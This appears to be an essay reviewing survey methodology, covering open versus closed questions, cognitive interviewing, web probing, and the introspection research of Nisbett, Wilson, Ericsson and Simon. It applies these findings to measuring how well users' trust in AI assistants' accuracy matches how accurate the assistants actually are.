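A list of answers reminds people of things they would not have thought of. When people name important events of the twentieth century, they seldom mention the invention of the computer, but many select it from a list. Leaving it out presumably doesn't mean they think it trivial. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a review of open questions in economics, recommends open questions for measuring attention and memory because response options direct people's attention and jog their memories.

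*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) also explains that most respondents stick to the listed options, even when the best answer is missing and they may add their own. Some choose an option without having an opinion. In two experiments described by Kalton and Schuman, 30% of respondents expressed a view on proposed laws that few people could have heard of. Offering "no opinion" as an option cut this to 10% or less. Similarly, a user who has never asked an assistant for a citation can still rate its citations 5 out of 7.

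Answers to open questions depend more on what happens to be on people's minds. Haaland and colleagues describe a study that asked small investors to write down the first past stock market episode that came to mind. The market's performance on the day of the survey affected which episode they recalled, which in turn affected the returns they expected. Similarly, a recent mistake by an assistant could affect which experiences a user recalls and how well they expect the assistant to perform. People who have just answered closed questions on a topic are also much more likely to mention the ideas in those questions when they answer an open one. A researcher who wants to know what users think of unprompted should therefore ask open questions before handing out a trust scale.

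Open questions also take more effort, and many people skip them. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions from its online surveys. On average, about 18% of people left them blank, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. Mental effort mattered most: the median rate for the most demanding questions was three times that for the easiest. Only 3% of Democrats failed to name their choice for the party's 2020 presidential nomination, while 52% of respondents skipped a question about "any other measures" to reduce racial inequality. (Some of that 52% may simply have had nothing to add.)

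In Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023), women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less formal education were more likely to skip open questions. Among those who answered, people with postgraduate degrees wrote 107 characters on average, compared with 74 for people with at most a high school diploma. Answers averaged 113 characters on computers and 80 on phones. If a researcher counts how many reasons each user gives for trusting an assistant, some of the differences between users will come from the device they used to answer.

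It is less clear whether fluency distorts the content of answers as well as their length. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) used data from American political surveys and found that almost everyone answered the open questions. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions. This seems to conflict with Pew's 18%, but the surveys Geer used had interviewers, and it is easier to leave a box on a screen empty than to give an interviewer no answer. Researchers can recover some of the lost effort in online surveys. In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues found that almost any short explanation stressing the quality and length of the answer improved what people wrote, while a bigger answer box helped only those who had been slow to respond to the survey.

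### Whether open answers reflect what matters to people

*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) reports an experiment in which people's open comments, on balance, reflected their important concerns. The experiment tested the worry that open answers could be a poor guide to what people care about if they just say the first thing that comes to mind. For example, a voter might mention a scandal because it was on the news last night and then vote on taxes. Geer suggested that pollsters use more open questions.

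Voting offers another check, because the issues that matter to people should help explain how they vote. In Repass's *Measuring Issues*, the issues people named themselves were a major component of their vote choice, but their opinions on issues pollsters had selected did not correlate with it. Repass attributes this to pollsters picking issues that politicians and the media are discussing, and to many people guessing an answer to avoid looking uninformed.

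Schuman and Presser were less enthusiastic about open questions, and reported indirect evidence that well-constructed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. In passages of their book quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they say they found no strong evidence that open questions are better, and warn that the wording of an open question can also limit answers in unintended ways. Still, they thought giving up open questions altogether would be a serious mistake.

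Cost has influenced practice more than any of these findings. In the 1940s, two divisions of a US government bureau disagreed about which form to use, and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld was brought in to settle the dispute. He judged that both forms produced about equally good data and that open questions were not worth the extra expense. Salganik, in *Wiki surveys*, likewise attributes the later dominance of closed questions to their ease of use rather than to proof that they measure better.

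### A comparison on trust

The closest comparison to trust in AI assistants concerns trust in information sources. For *Can we trust measures of trust?*, Brosius, Hameleers and van der Meer (2021) surveyed people in Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US on 19 and 20 March 2020. The survey asked people to list the five sources they found most trustworthy for information about the coronavirus, then, on the next page, to rate 16 sources from 1 ("very untrustworthy") to 7 ("very trustworthy"). Everyone answered both questions in the same order, which let the researchers compare each person's two answers but meant the survey was not a split-ballot experiment. They dropped 185 people, about one in ten, whose open answers made no sense, and analysed the remaining 1,727.

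The researchers' list matched people's answers well. It left out healthcare workers (named by 9.1% of people), local news (7.6%) and Facebook (5.0%). Not counting these and vague answers such as "the news", 78.8% of people named nothing that was missing from the list. The match was much better than in the work-values experiment, perhaps because there are fewer kinds of news source than things to want from a job.

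In their open answers, people left out sources that they trusted. They rated health organisations highest but named TV stations most often.

| Source | Average rating by people who did not name it | Average rating by people who named it |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 5.32 | 6.48 |
| National health organisation | 5.39 | 6.28 |
| Government | 4.47 | 5.67 |
| TV | 3.92 | 4.95 |

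People who named a source rated it about one point higher than people who didn't, so naming a source is some evidence of trust, although some may also have rated a source highly to be consistent with having just named it. People who left the WHO off their lists still gave it 5.32 on average, which is more than TV got from the people who had named TV. Brosius and colleagues suggest that people name what they use and remember. They also suggest that their instructions may have steered people away from health organisations by giving "any media sources or people they know" as examples. The limit of five answers could have had some effect too, since a person who trusts eight sources has to leave out three.

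This seems to conflict with Geer's result and with Krosnick's conclusion that people do not simply answer open questions with whatever is most salient. The findings are compatible if people mention things that matter to them but leave out other things that also matter. In that case, an open answer is stronger evidence that the things it mentions matter to the person than that the things it omits do not.

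Brosius and colleagues also found that 52.8% of people named at least one specific outlet, such as BBC News, rather than a type of source such as TV. These people tended to report more trust in the media in general. The direction of causation is unclear, but they may have had their favourite outlets in mind when they rated "the news". Ratings of "AI assistants" could have the same problem, because one person may think of the model they pay for and another of their bank's chatbot.

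Finally, some people used the open question to reject its premise. One wrote, "I don't trust a lot of information because it is so conflicting", and others said that they had to check everything first or that the virus was a lie. On the rating scale, they would all have had to express these different views as low ratings.

### From categories to degrees of belief

Most of these experiments compare the categories people choose, such as a job quality, a political issue or a news source. Kalton and Schuman note that researchers mainly use open questions when the many possible answers have no natural order. Calibration concerns a degree of belief, such as the percentage of citations a user expects to be correct, and percentages do have a natural order.

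The findings carry over well to questions about trust in assistants that are also about categories, such as which tasks people use an assistant for, what they worry about and why they trust it. If an interviewer asks the policy analyst what she doesn't trust the assistant with and she mentions only citations, she may still distrust its arithmetic. A checklist would remind her of arithmetic, but some people who had never thought about the assistant's arithmetic would tick it too.

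How often people mention something does not measure how strongly they believe it. Counting mentions would have put TV above the WHO. Suppose 30% of users name citations as a weak point when asked an open question, and 60% tick citations on a list. Neither figure estimates how accurate users think the citations are. Of two users who name citations, one might believe 40% of the citations are correct and the other 75%. If 60% are actually correct, the first user undertrusts the assistant by 20 percentage points and the second overtrusts it by 15.

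The form of a question can also distort answers about degrees and amounts, though not by reminding people of options they had forgotten. In one survey, 34% of people reported high success in life on a scale numbered from −5 to 5, but only 13% did on a scale from 0 to 10. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which telephone interviewers asked whether a family's income was above a series of amounts. When the amounts started at $5,000 and went up, 37.5% of people reported $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when they started at $25,000 and went down. Most people know their income far better than they know an assistant's accuracy, so a researcher who asks "Is it right more than half the time? More than 60%?" should expect similar distortion.

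Asking users how many of 100 citations they expect to be correct avoids this particular problem. The question is open in form, although its answer is a number. Not everyone will find it easy. When researchers in the 1960s asked British television viewers what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes, only one of 246 knew how to work out a proportion. Counting out of 100 is probably easier, but the experiments on jobs, votes and news sources can't show whether it measures users' beliefs more accurately.

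There is some evidence that open answers can change the apparent direction of an attitude. *Ambivalence About International Trade in Open- and Closed-ended Survey Responses* (Chang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) compared open and closed answers in a 2016 US election survey. In the open answers, Americans' views of trade were more ambivalent, and in many cases more negative, than closed questions had suggested. However, the open answers came from general prompts about likes and dislikes, so people who brought up trade probably cared about it more than most. A middling score on a Likert trust scale could hide similar ambivalence about an AI assistant.

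Researchers can also use the two forms in sequence, first asking users openly which tasks they give an assistant, then building a list from the answers and asking a new sample for a number for each task. Salganik describes a survey in New York that let participants add to the list while taking it. The mayor's office started with 25 ideas for a greener city, participants submitted 464 more, and eight of the ten most popular ideas came from participants. That is unsurprising given how many they submitted, but a survey restricted to the original 25 would have missed all eight. A list of tasks would also need an option for "I have never used it for this", because otherwise a guess about an unfamiliar task would count as overtrust or undertrust.

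## What follow-up probes reveal about trust questions

Two people who tick 5 for "I trust the assistant" may have different products, tasks and risks in mind. Survey researchers can find this out with a cognitive interview, in which they ask a person a survey question and then ask how they understood it and chose their answer.

### A cognitive interview, step by step

The interviewer first reads out the question, for instance "How much do you trust the assistant, from 1 to 7?" The respondent thinks aloud while answering, saying whatever comes to mind. The policy analyst might say that the assistant is good at summaries, mention the problem with the citation, and choose a 5. The interviewer mostly stays quiet, apart from reminding her to keep talking.

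Thinking aloud isn't always clear enough to interpret, as Conrad, Davis and colleagues explain in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025), so interviewers usually add probes. They write some in advance and improvise others. An interviewer testing the trust question could use one probe for each of the four steps of answering:

| Step | Probe | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
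| Understanding | What does "trust" mean to you in this question? | She took it to be about the privacy of her documents |
| Recall | Which occasions were you thinking of? | She remembered only the past week |
| Judgement | How did you get from those occasions to an overall view? | One invented citation outweighed fifty decent summaries |
| Choice of option | Why 5, and not 4 or 6? | She never uses the ends of a scale |

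None of these probes suggests an answer. Paul Beatty and Gordon Willis, who classified probes in a 2007 article, also focused on kinds that don't mention a specific problem.

Cognitive interviews are better at finding problems with meaning than with memory. *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (Conrad and Blair, 2003) describes an experiment with 40 interviews. Per question, interviewers found 0.13 problems with the meaning of words and 0.11 with the question's logic, but only 0.02 with time periods and 0.04 with memory and mental arithmetic. One reason is that people often retrieve memories automatically and can't describe how they did it. If the analyst reports no trouble remembering how the assistant has performed, that is weak evidence that she remembered it correctly.

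Researchers use follow-up probes to test the question. If three out of ten people take "trust" to be about privacy, the researcher rewrites the question and doesn't adjust anyone's trust score. There is some evidence that this works. Conrad and Blair describe a 1997 study in which Willis and Susan Schechter used cognitive interviews to predict how rewording five questions would change the answers in field tests. The predictions held for four questions and partly for the fifth. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, compared five ways of evaluating questions and found that the methods often ranked the same questions differently, but that cognitive interviews agreed considerably with statistical estimates of validity.

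Small numbers of interviews can miss serious problems, however. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) simulated tests of different sizes and found that larger samples consistently turned up serious problems that small ones had missed. Even when a few interviews reveal a misreading, they can't show whether it affects 5% of users or 50%.

### Probes in large surveys

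In 1966 Howard Schuman proposed that interviewers probe a random selection of survey answers, rather than all of them, to find out how common a misreading is. Singer and Couper (2017) explain in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* that this "random probe" limits the cost of recording and sorting the answers, and that the random selection lets researchers generalise to the whole sample.

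Suppose 1,200 people fill in the 12-statement Jian scale and each explains one randomly chosen rating. The researcher then gets about 100 explanations for every statement. If 31 of the 100 people who explain their rating of "The system is reliable" turn out to have misread the statement, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%, which is a wide range but still enough to tell a common misreading from a rare one.

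Web probing puts such probes into an online survey, where people type their answers. Landesvatter (2024), in *Methods for the Classification of Data from Open-Ended Questions in Surveys*, distinguishes probes about why someone chose an option from probes about a term in the question. Respondents have no interviewer to please or take hints from, but unless a language model does the probing, nobody can ask them what they meant by "it depends".

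### Who "most people" are

The most relevant study of this kind is about trust in people rather than machines. Social scientists have long measured trust in strangers by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". In *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, Landesvatter and Bauer (2024) used web probing to check whether people who answer this question have strangers in mind.

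In July 2021, researchers surveyed 1,500 people in the US. Everyone answered the "most people" trust question and two alternatives, about "people you meet for the first time" and "a total stranger", in random order. After each question, they answered a probe such as "who came to your mind when you were thinking about 'most people'?" Some answers, such as "A person sitting next to me at a game", were what the researchers had hoped for, but others, such as "My friends back in high school", were not.

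| Question about | Thought of someone they knew | Average trust (0 to 1) | Extra trust among those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 31% | 0.42 | 0.064 |
| People you meet for the first time | 30% | 0.40 | 0.037 |
| A total stranger | 13% | 0.33 | 0.023 |

Nearly a third of respondents interpreted the standard question about trust in strangers as partly or wholly about people they knew. They also reported more trust. The difference of 0.064 is about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale they used.

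Thinking of friends may not have raised respondents' trust scores. Landesvatter and Bauer randomised the question order but not whom people thought of. Trusting people may be more likely to think of friends, or some respondents may have picked a person afterwards to fit the rating they had given. Landesvatter and Bauer suggest testing this by prompting randomly chosen people to think of particular kinds of person.

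The effect on the average is also smaller than the paper implies. Landesvatter and Bauer write that excluding these respondents would change the averages by the full difference, which is 0.064 for "most people". But they are only 31% of the sample, so excluding them would lower that average by about 0.02. The average for "a total stranger" is 0.09 lower than for "most people", but the smaller share of people thinking of friends can account for only about 0.01 of that. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the word "stranger" or the different response scales. What people have in mind therefore matters more for interpreting one person's score than for interpreting the average of 1,500 people.

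The answers, almost 7,500 including those to further questions, were too many to sort by hand. Three people labelled 1,000, and the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on these to label the rest. It was right 87% of the time but found only 71% of the answers that mentioned someone the respondent knew. A rough correction for its errors would raise the share of such answers for "most people" from 31% to about 37% and leave the share for "a total stranger" at about 12%, so the contrast between the two questions is probably larger than in the published figures.

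In an earlier British study by Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith (2010), people thought aloud about the "most people" question, and 42% thought of people they knew while 22% thought of people they didn't. The first figure is not far from the corrected American one. The second is much lower than the American study's 69%, largely because the researchers sorted the answers differently. Landesvatter and Bauer counted everyone who didn't mention an acquaintance as thinking of strangers, including people who wrote something like "just people as a whole". Sturgis and Smith had separate categories for answers that fitted neither group.

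Some people may not think of anyone in particular. In Eric Uslaner's analysis of think-aloud answers to the same question in a 2000 American survey, 58% referred to a general view of the world and 23% to personal experiences. Landesvatter and Bauer's probe about who came to mind may have led people with a general outlook to name someone anyway, though some wrote "No specific person".

### Which assistant, and for what?

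Philosophers often describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys* points out that survey questions usually leave out X, and that people may differ in what they take B to be. For example, people with more education or exposure to science may have a different idea of what a scientist is. In 2009, the economist John Ermisch and colleagues criticised general trust questions for also leaving out the stakes.

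"I trust the assistant" leaves out the product, the version, the task and the stakes. Two probes could fill in the gaps:

- Which assistant did you have in mind, and when did you last use it?
- What were you using it for, and what would a mistake have cost you?

The date is there because many users don't know which version they have, but a researcher can often work it out from when they used it. Suppose that the analyst and her colleague both rate their trust at 5 and then answer the probes like this:

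| | Analyst | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Her employer's paid assistant | A free chatbot on his phone |
| Last used | This morning | Last spring, two versions ago |
| Task | Summarising reports | Finding citations |
| Cost of a mistake | A few minutes of editing | A false reference in a published briefing |

Suppose both also say, in reply to a separate question, that they expect 80 out of 100 answers to be correct. If her assistant gets 95% of summaries right and his chatbot got 60% of citations right, she undertrusts hers by 15 points and he overtrusted his by 20, even though they gave identical ratings. They may also be describing different attitudes, because she has so little to lose that Vereschak and colleagues might call hers confidence rather than trust.

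The probes showed which reliability figure the researcher should compare each person's belief with. If the colleague's chatbot has improved since last spring, a test of the current version would be the wrong comparison, because the experience he described was with an earlier version.

Landesvatter and Bauer's percentages can't be carried over to AI assistants, where differences in what users have in mind could be more systematic. A preliminary analysis of their data found no sign that whom people thought of depended on demographic characteristics. If that is right, this variation adds mostly noise to comparisons between groups. But people who use assistants for work probably think of different products and tasks from people who use them for fun, so a difference in trust between the two groups could come from what they had in mind.

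King's College London describes a survey that asked about several aspects of trust in governments and scientists, including competence, reliance and shared values. The answers were so closely related that the researchers recommended combining them into one score, which is a reason to worry less about these distinctions. However, the result only shows that people who rated one aspect highly tended to rate the others highly, and they may not all have been rating the same thing.

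A researcher could put the missing details into the question from the start, for example by asking how much people trust the assistant they used most this week to find citations for a document with their name on it. A similar change, replacing "most people" with "a total stranger", more than halved the share of people who thought of someone they knew. But specific questions need testing too. When Landesvatter and Bauer asked about trusting a total stranger in particular situations, such as looking after a child or another loved one, the share of respondents who thought of someone they knew was, if anything, slightly higher than for the plain stranger question. One thought of "a former neighbor" who was a single father. Similarly, a user who has never asked for citations may rate the most similar thing they have done.

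### Problems that probes create

A probe can give respondents an idea they didn't already have. Conrad and colleagues tested this in interviews about a health questionnaire, using deliberately unlikely interpretations. One question was about how important it is that people are judged by their own actions rather than their family's. In one group, interviewers then asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other, interviewers asked respondents who they had pictured doing the judging.

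The researchers analysed 67 of the interviews. People who got the leading probes accepted the unlikely interpretation, fully or partly, 45.2% of the time. People who got the open probes volunteered it only 22.8% of the time, and more than half of those answers also included another interpretation. The effect was stronger among people without a bachelor's degree, who accepted 53% of the suggested interpretations, than among graduates, who accepted 31%. An interviewer who asks "Were you thinking of citations?" could therefore overestimate how many users were, especially among the less educated.

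Even an open probe can cause trouble if nothing the respondent said prompted it. *Inside the Black Box* (Garas, Blair and Conrad, 2003) describes an interview in which a man said that getting AIDS was an "extremely serious" threat to a person's health. This was a good answer, but the interviewer then asked what he thought the question meant, and he became "kind of confused" and wondered whether it depended on the size of the person. It is unclear whether the probe confused him or he had been confused all along.

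Garas and colleagues had four judges assess interviews like this one. When a respondent had shown signs of difficulty before the probe and then described a problem, at least one judge agreed there was a problem in 23 of 29 cases (79%). When the respondent had shown no such signs, at least one judge agreed in 14 of 26 cases (54%). The samples are small and the judges could be wrong too, but the difference suggests that unprompted probes produce more false alarms.

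Conrad and Blair tested whether interviewers should probe less. Four experienced interviewers worked in their usual way, while four less experienced ones learned to probe only when the respondent showed signs of difficulty, with questions such as "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" Each interviewer conducted five interviews using a 49-question questionnaire, and four other people listened to the recordings and noted any problems.

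The interviewers and listeners often disagreed about whether a question had a problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.24 for the usual method and 0.38 for restricted probing. At least one of the four listeners found a problem in 42% of the questions, or about 20 per interview. All four found a problem in only 0.4% of the questions, or about one in every five interviews. Restricted probing seems to have improved agreement, although the two groups of interviewers also differed in experience.

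For trust questions, though, probing only respondents who sound unsure has a serious drawback, because it misses those who don't know they have misunderstood. Someone might think of old school friends when asked about "most people", or assume that "the assistant" means the one on their phone, and answer without hesitating. An open probe for everyone, like Landesvatter and Bauer's, catches these people at the risk of some invented answers.

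Some researchers don't think analysts have to agree. Kristen Miller, who treats cognitive interviews as a way to study how people interpret questions, prefers to judge the interviews by standards such as credibility. Conrad, in *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, replies that two contradictory analyses can't both be right. He also doubts that analysts can remove an interviewer's influence after the interview, since probes may change what respondents think.

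Judges agree more about questions than about individual respondents. Conrad and Blair published another study of the two probing styles in 2009. According to the summary in Conrad's *Cognitive Interviewing*, probes that went beyond what respondents had said again led interviewers to see problems that most judges did not. The judges often disagreed about individual answers, but they were fairly consistent about which questions most needed repair. That level of agreement is good enough for rewriting a trust scale, but not for deciding from one interview whether the analyst's 5 should be a 4.

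Part of the difficulty is that "Is there a problem here?" is a vague question to ask a listener. In the experiment with leading probes, coders only had to decide whether a respondent had accepted, rejected or replaced an interpretation, and their kappa was .83. A researcher who codes which product and task a user mentioned can probably expect agreement closer to .83.

### Explaining the question during the interview

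Probing shows researchers how a respondent misunderstood a question, but usually too late to help that respondent. Interviewers could instead explain the question on the spot, but standard survey practice forbids this because they might explain it in different ways or push people towards an answer. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer has to repeat the question or say "whatever it means to you".

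Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested the alternative in an experiment they published in 1997. Their first report, *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, describes 43 telephone interviews by professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau. The 12 questions came from government surveys, and respondents answered them about fictional people and homes. Half of the interviewers stuck to the script, while the other half could explain the questions however they liked.

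One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some respondents had a floor plan with a room containing a toilet and a sink, which is clearly a half bathroom. Others had a plan where the room contained only one fixture. The official definition requires two, but respondents could not know this unless the interviewer explained it.

| | Scripted interviews | Flexible interviews |
|---|---|---|
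| Correct in simple cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct in complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length | 3.41 minutes | 11.47 minutes |

Flexible interviewing tripled accuracy in the complicated cases but more than tripled the length of the interview. Schober, Conrad and Fricker later tried three compromises in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, such as explaining only when respondents asked for help. These interviews took between seven and eight minutes, and their accuracy fell in between. Across all five methods, each extra minute added about seven percentage points of accuracy in the complicated cases. Answers were more accurate when interviewers also offered unrequested explanations, because people don't always realise that they need help.

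These were laboratory experiments, but flexible interviewing also seems to work in practice. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that flexible interviewing improved the quality of answers in a national face-to-face survey without making the answers depend much more on who the interviewer was.

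Schober and Conrad could calculate accuracy because they had written the fictional cases themselves and official definitions settled the doubtful ones, so every question had a correct answer. A trust question has no such answer. An interviewer can tell the analyst that "the assistant" means the one she uses at work and that the question is about citations from the past month. But no definition can settle whether her attitude to those citations is a 5 or a 6, and an interviewer who tried to help her decide would influence her answer.

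Flexible clarification can therefore ensure that people rate the same thing, but not that their ratings are right. Researchers can also check some of what people say in reply to probes. If the analyst says she was thinking of the citations she asked for last week, her chat history will show whether she asked for any.

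## Whether people can report their reasons, and whether asking changes their trust

The analyst's chat history can show whether she asked for citations last week, but not whether they are the reason she ticked 5. She may not know the reason and may come up with a plausible one because somebody asked. Having to give reasons may also change her trust, so the interviewer measures something that wasn't there before.

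### Invented reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

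According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer "why" questions with theories about what usually causes such a choice. Their answers are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an outsider could often have guessed the same cause. In one experiment, students read an extract from a novel and said how two descriptive passages had affected its emotional impact. Students whose copies lacked those passages predicted almost the same effects, but neither passage made a detectable difference.

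A third experiment is more worrying for research on trust. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a foreign accent who came across as either warm or cold. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating and said that this had made them like him less. In fact, disliking him had made them find these qualities irritating. Similarly, a user might rate an assistant's accuracy highly because they enjoy its friendly tone, then sincerely explain that they like it because it is accurate.

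The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have followed a shopper's habit of holding off on the first items they see. If so, position mattered only because it set the order in which people looked, and someone who said the last pair seemed best may have described their thinking correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that they themselves chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. So the experiments show that people can be badly mistaken about their reasons, but not how often they are.

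### Current thoughts and later explanations

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that whether people can report their reasons depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are paying attention to, and can often still do so just afterwards. If asked about something they never noticed or have since forgotten, they have to infer an answer. Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were of this kind. For example, researchers asked some people why they had behaved differently from participants in another group, a comparison the people being asked had never made.

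One of Ericsson and Simon's examples is a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. Reports of current thoughts are much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had just said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

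Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, how they feel, what they think of things and what they plan to do. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people can report why they think and act as they do. This disagreement poses little problem for measuring calibration, since the gap formulas use the analyst's belief about the citations, not its cause. Her reasons do matter for judging whether her trust rests on good evidence.

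However, sorting cards is much simpler than forming an opinion of an assistant over several months. Ericsson and Simon warn that people can't simply recall the answer when a question requires them to summarise many occasions, as "Why do you trust the assistant?" does. A researcher would do better to have the analyst think aloud while she decides whether to check a citation. If she says "I know this author, so I'll leave it", she is reporting a thought she had at the time, but the assistant's tone may also have influenced her even if she doesn't mention it.

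### Reasons for not voting

Ordinary surveys provide some evidence that people's stated reasons are not just made up. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, used two face-to-face surveys about the 2013 German election, one of 2,001 people before it and one of 1,906 people after it. Interviewers asked those who did not plan to vote, or had not voted, for their most important reason. Reasons made up on the spot should have had little to do with people's other answers, whereas someone who really stayed at home because parties are selfish should also agree that parties care only about votes.

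People's reasons matched their answers to all four related closed questions after the election, but only the one about parties before it. The reasons also helped to predict turnout. For example, low political interest was more strongly related to not voting when non-voters had named it as their reason. Five of eight such comparisons showed a significantly stronger relationship, three after the election and two before. This partly repeats the first finding, because non-voters who call themselves uninterested also rate their interest lower, which widens the gap between their ratings and voters' ratings.

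The kinds of reason differed too:

| Share of all reasons given | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and politicians are selfish | 30.4% | 10.5% |
| Circumstances, such as illness or lack of time | 10.0% | 26.5% |

The increase in the second row is unsurprising, since few people know in August that they will be ill in September. But this increase can't explain the whole drop in the first row, because the number of people who blamed selfish parties fell from 70 to 30 in samples of similar size. Some of the angry people may have voted, or people may find it easy to blame politicians when they have to justify something they haven't done yet.

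Silber and colleagues could not check whether any individual's stated reason was true. Someone who dislikes all the parties but didn't vote because of the rain might blame the parties and also rate them badly, so a match between open and closed answers doesn't rule out made-up reasons. Still, the results favour asking about the past, so "Why did you check that citation yesterday?" is probably a better probe than "When would you check a citation?"

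### When giving reasons changes the attitude

Thinking about reasons can change what people want. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

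Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. They were probably not trying to impress anyone, because they chose their posters in private and knew nobody would collect their reasons.

Wilson and colleagues think that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, adopt the attitude those reasons imply, and later gradually return to their old attitude. For example, it may be easier to say what is funny about a cat than what is good about a Monet.

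Wilson and Dunn (2004) review similar experiments in *Self-Knowledge*. In two studies from the 1980s, analysing reasons weakened the correlation between the feelings people expressed and what they later did. In another, it made people worse at predicting their own behaviour. If the same happens with trust, a rating given after a long discussion of reasons will be a poorer guide to how much someone relies on an assistant than one given straight away.

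Analysing reasons can also make judgments less accurate. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. Whether that made them wrong is debatable, because taste in jam is subjective. Wilson and Dunn describe a basketball experiment that avoids this problem because predictions can be checked against results. Fans who analysed their reasons predicted the winners less accurately. This finding is the closest of these to calibration, because a citation is also either right or wrong regardless of the user's preferences.

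The poster result calls for caution because only nine students chose a humorous poster, eight in one group and one in the other. More broadly, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2023 book that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgment fails to replicate, as Dewey explains in the review *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*. That general criticism doesn't settle whether the experiments on giving reasons would replicate.

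The effect also seems to depend on how much people know about the subject. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not the attitudes of those who knew a lot. A probe may therefore sway someone who started using an assistant last week more easily than someone who has used it every day for a year.

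### Explaining how something works

Asking people how something works has a more predictable effect than asking why they like it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write step-by-step explanations of some of them, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, apparently because explaining the devices had revealed gaps in their knowledge that they weren't aware of. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories.

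The analyst may likewise think she knows how the assistant finds citations until an interviewer asks her to explain it. It is less certain that her trust would then fall. An earlier study found that people who explained how political policies would work became less sure of their understanding and more moderate in their views. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated those experiments in 2021, people again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their political positions stayed as extreme as before.

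Lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. If an analyst has checked 200 of an assistant's citations and found 120 correct, she has good reason to expect about 60% of its other citations to be correct, even if she doesn't know how the assistant produces them. If an interviewer's questions made her notice this gap in her knowledge and lower her estimate to 40%, her trust would become less well calibrated.

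### Probes as a treatment

Other probes could improve calibration. Suppose the analyst says that 80 out of 100 citations are correct. When the interviewer asks how many she has looked up, she remembers five, two of which were wrong, and lowers her answer to 60. If the actual figure is 60%, the interview has reduced her overtrust from 20 points to zero, though with some luck, since five citations are a very small sample. A researcher who reports only the second answer will correctly conclude that she is well calibrated, but users who haven't been interviewed may still believe 80%.

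It isn't obvious which of the two answers is her real opinion. Bortolotti discusses the philosopher Richard Moran's view that people can gain authority over an attitude by forming or defending it for what they take to be the best reasons. That view would favour the 60. But if the analyst drifts back to her old opinion, as the students with the posters seem to have done, the 80 may better predict what she does next month. Researchers can report both answers.

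The simplest precaution is to collect the rating before asking about it. For online surveys, Behr and Neuert (2023) advise putting the probe on a separate screen from the closed question. This protects the first answer, but on a 12-statement trust scale, a probe after the first statement could still affect answers to the other 11.

Short written probes seem to have small effects. Hadler (2025), in *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys*, randomly assigned people to answer the same questions with or without open probes. With probes, more people abandoned the survey, and more went back and changed earlier answers, but in most cases the probes did not affect how people answered the survey questions. An hour-long conversation about an assistant's mistakes might well have a larger effect.

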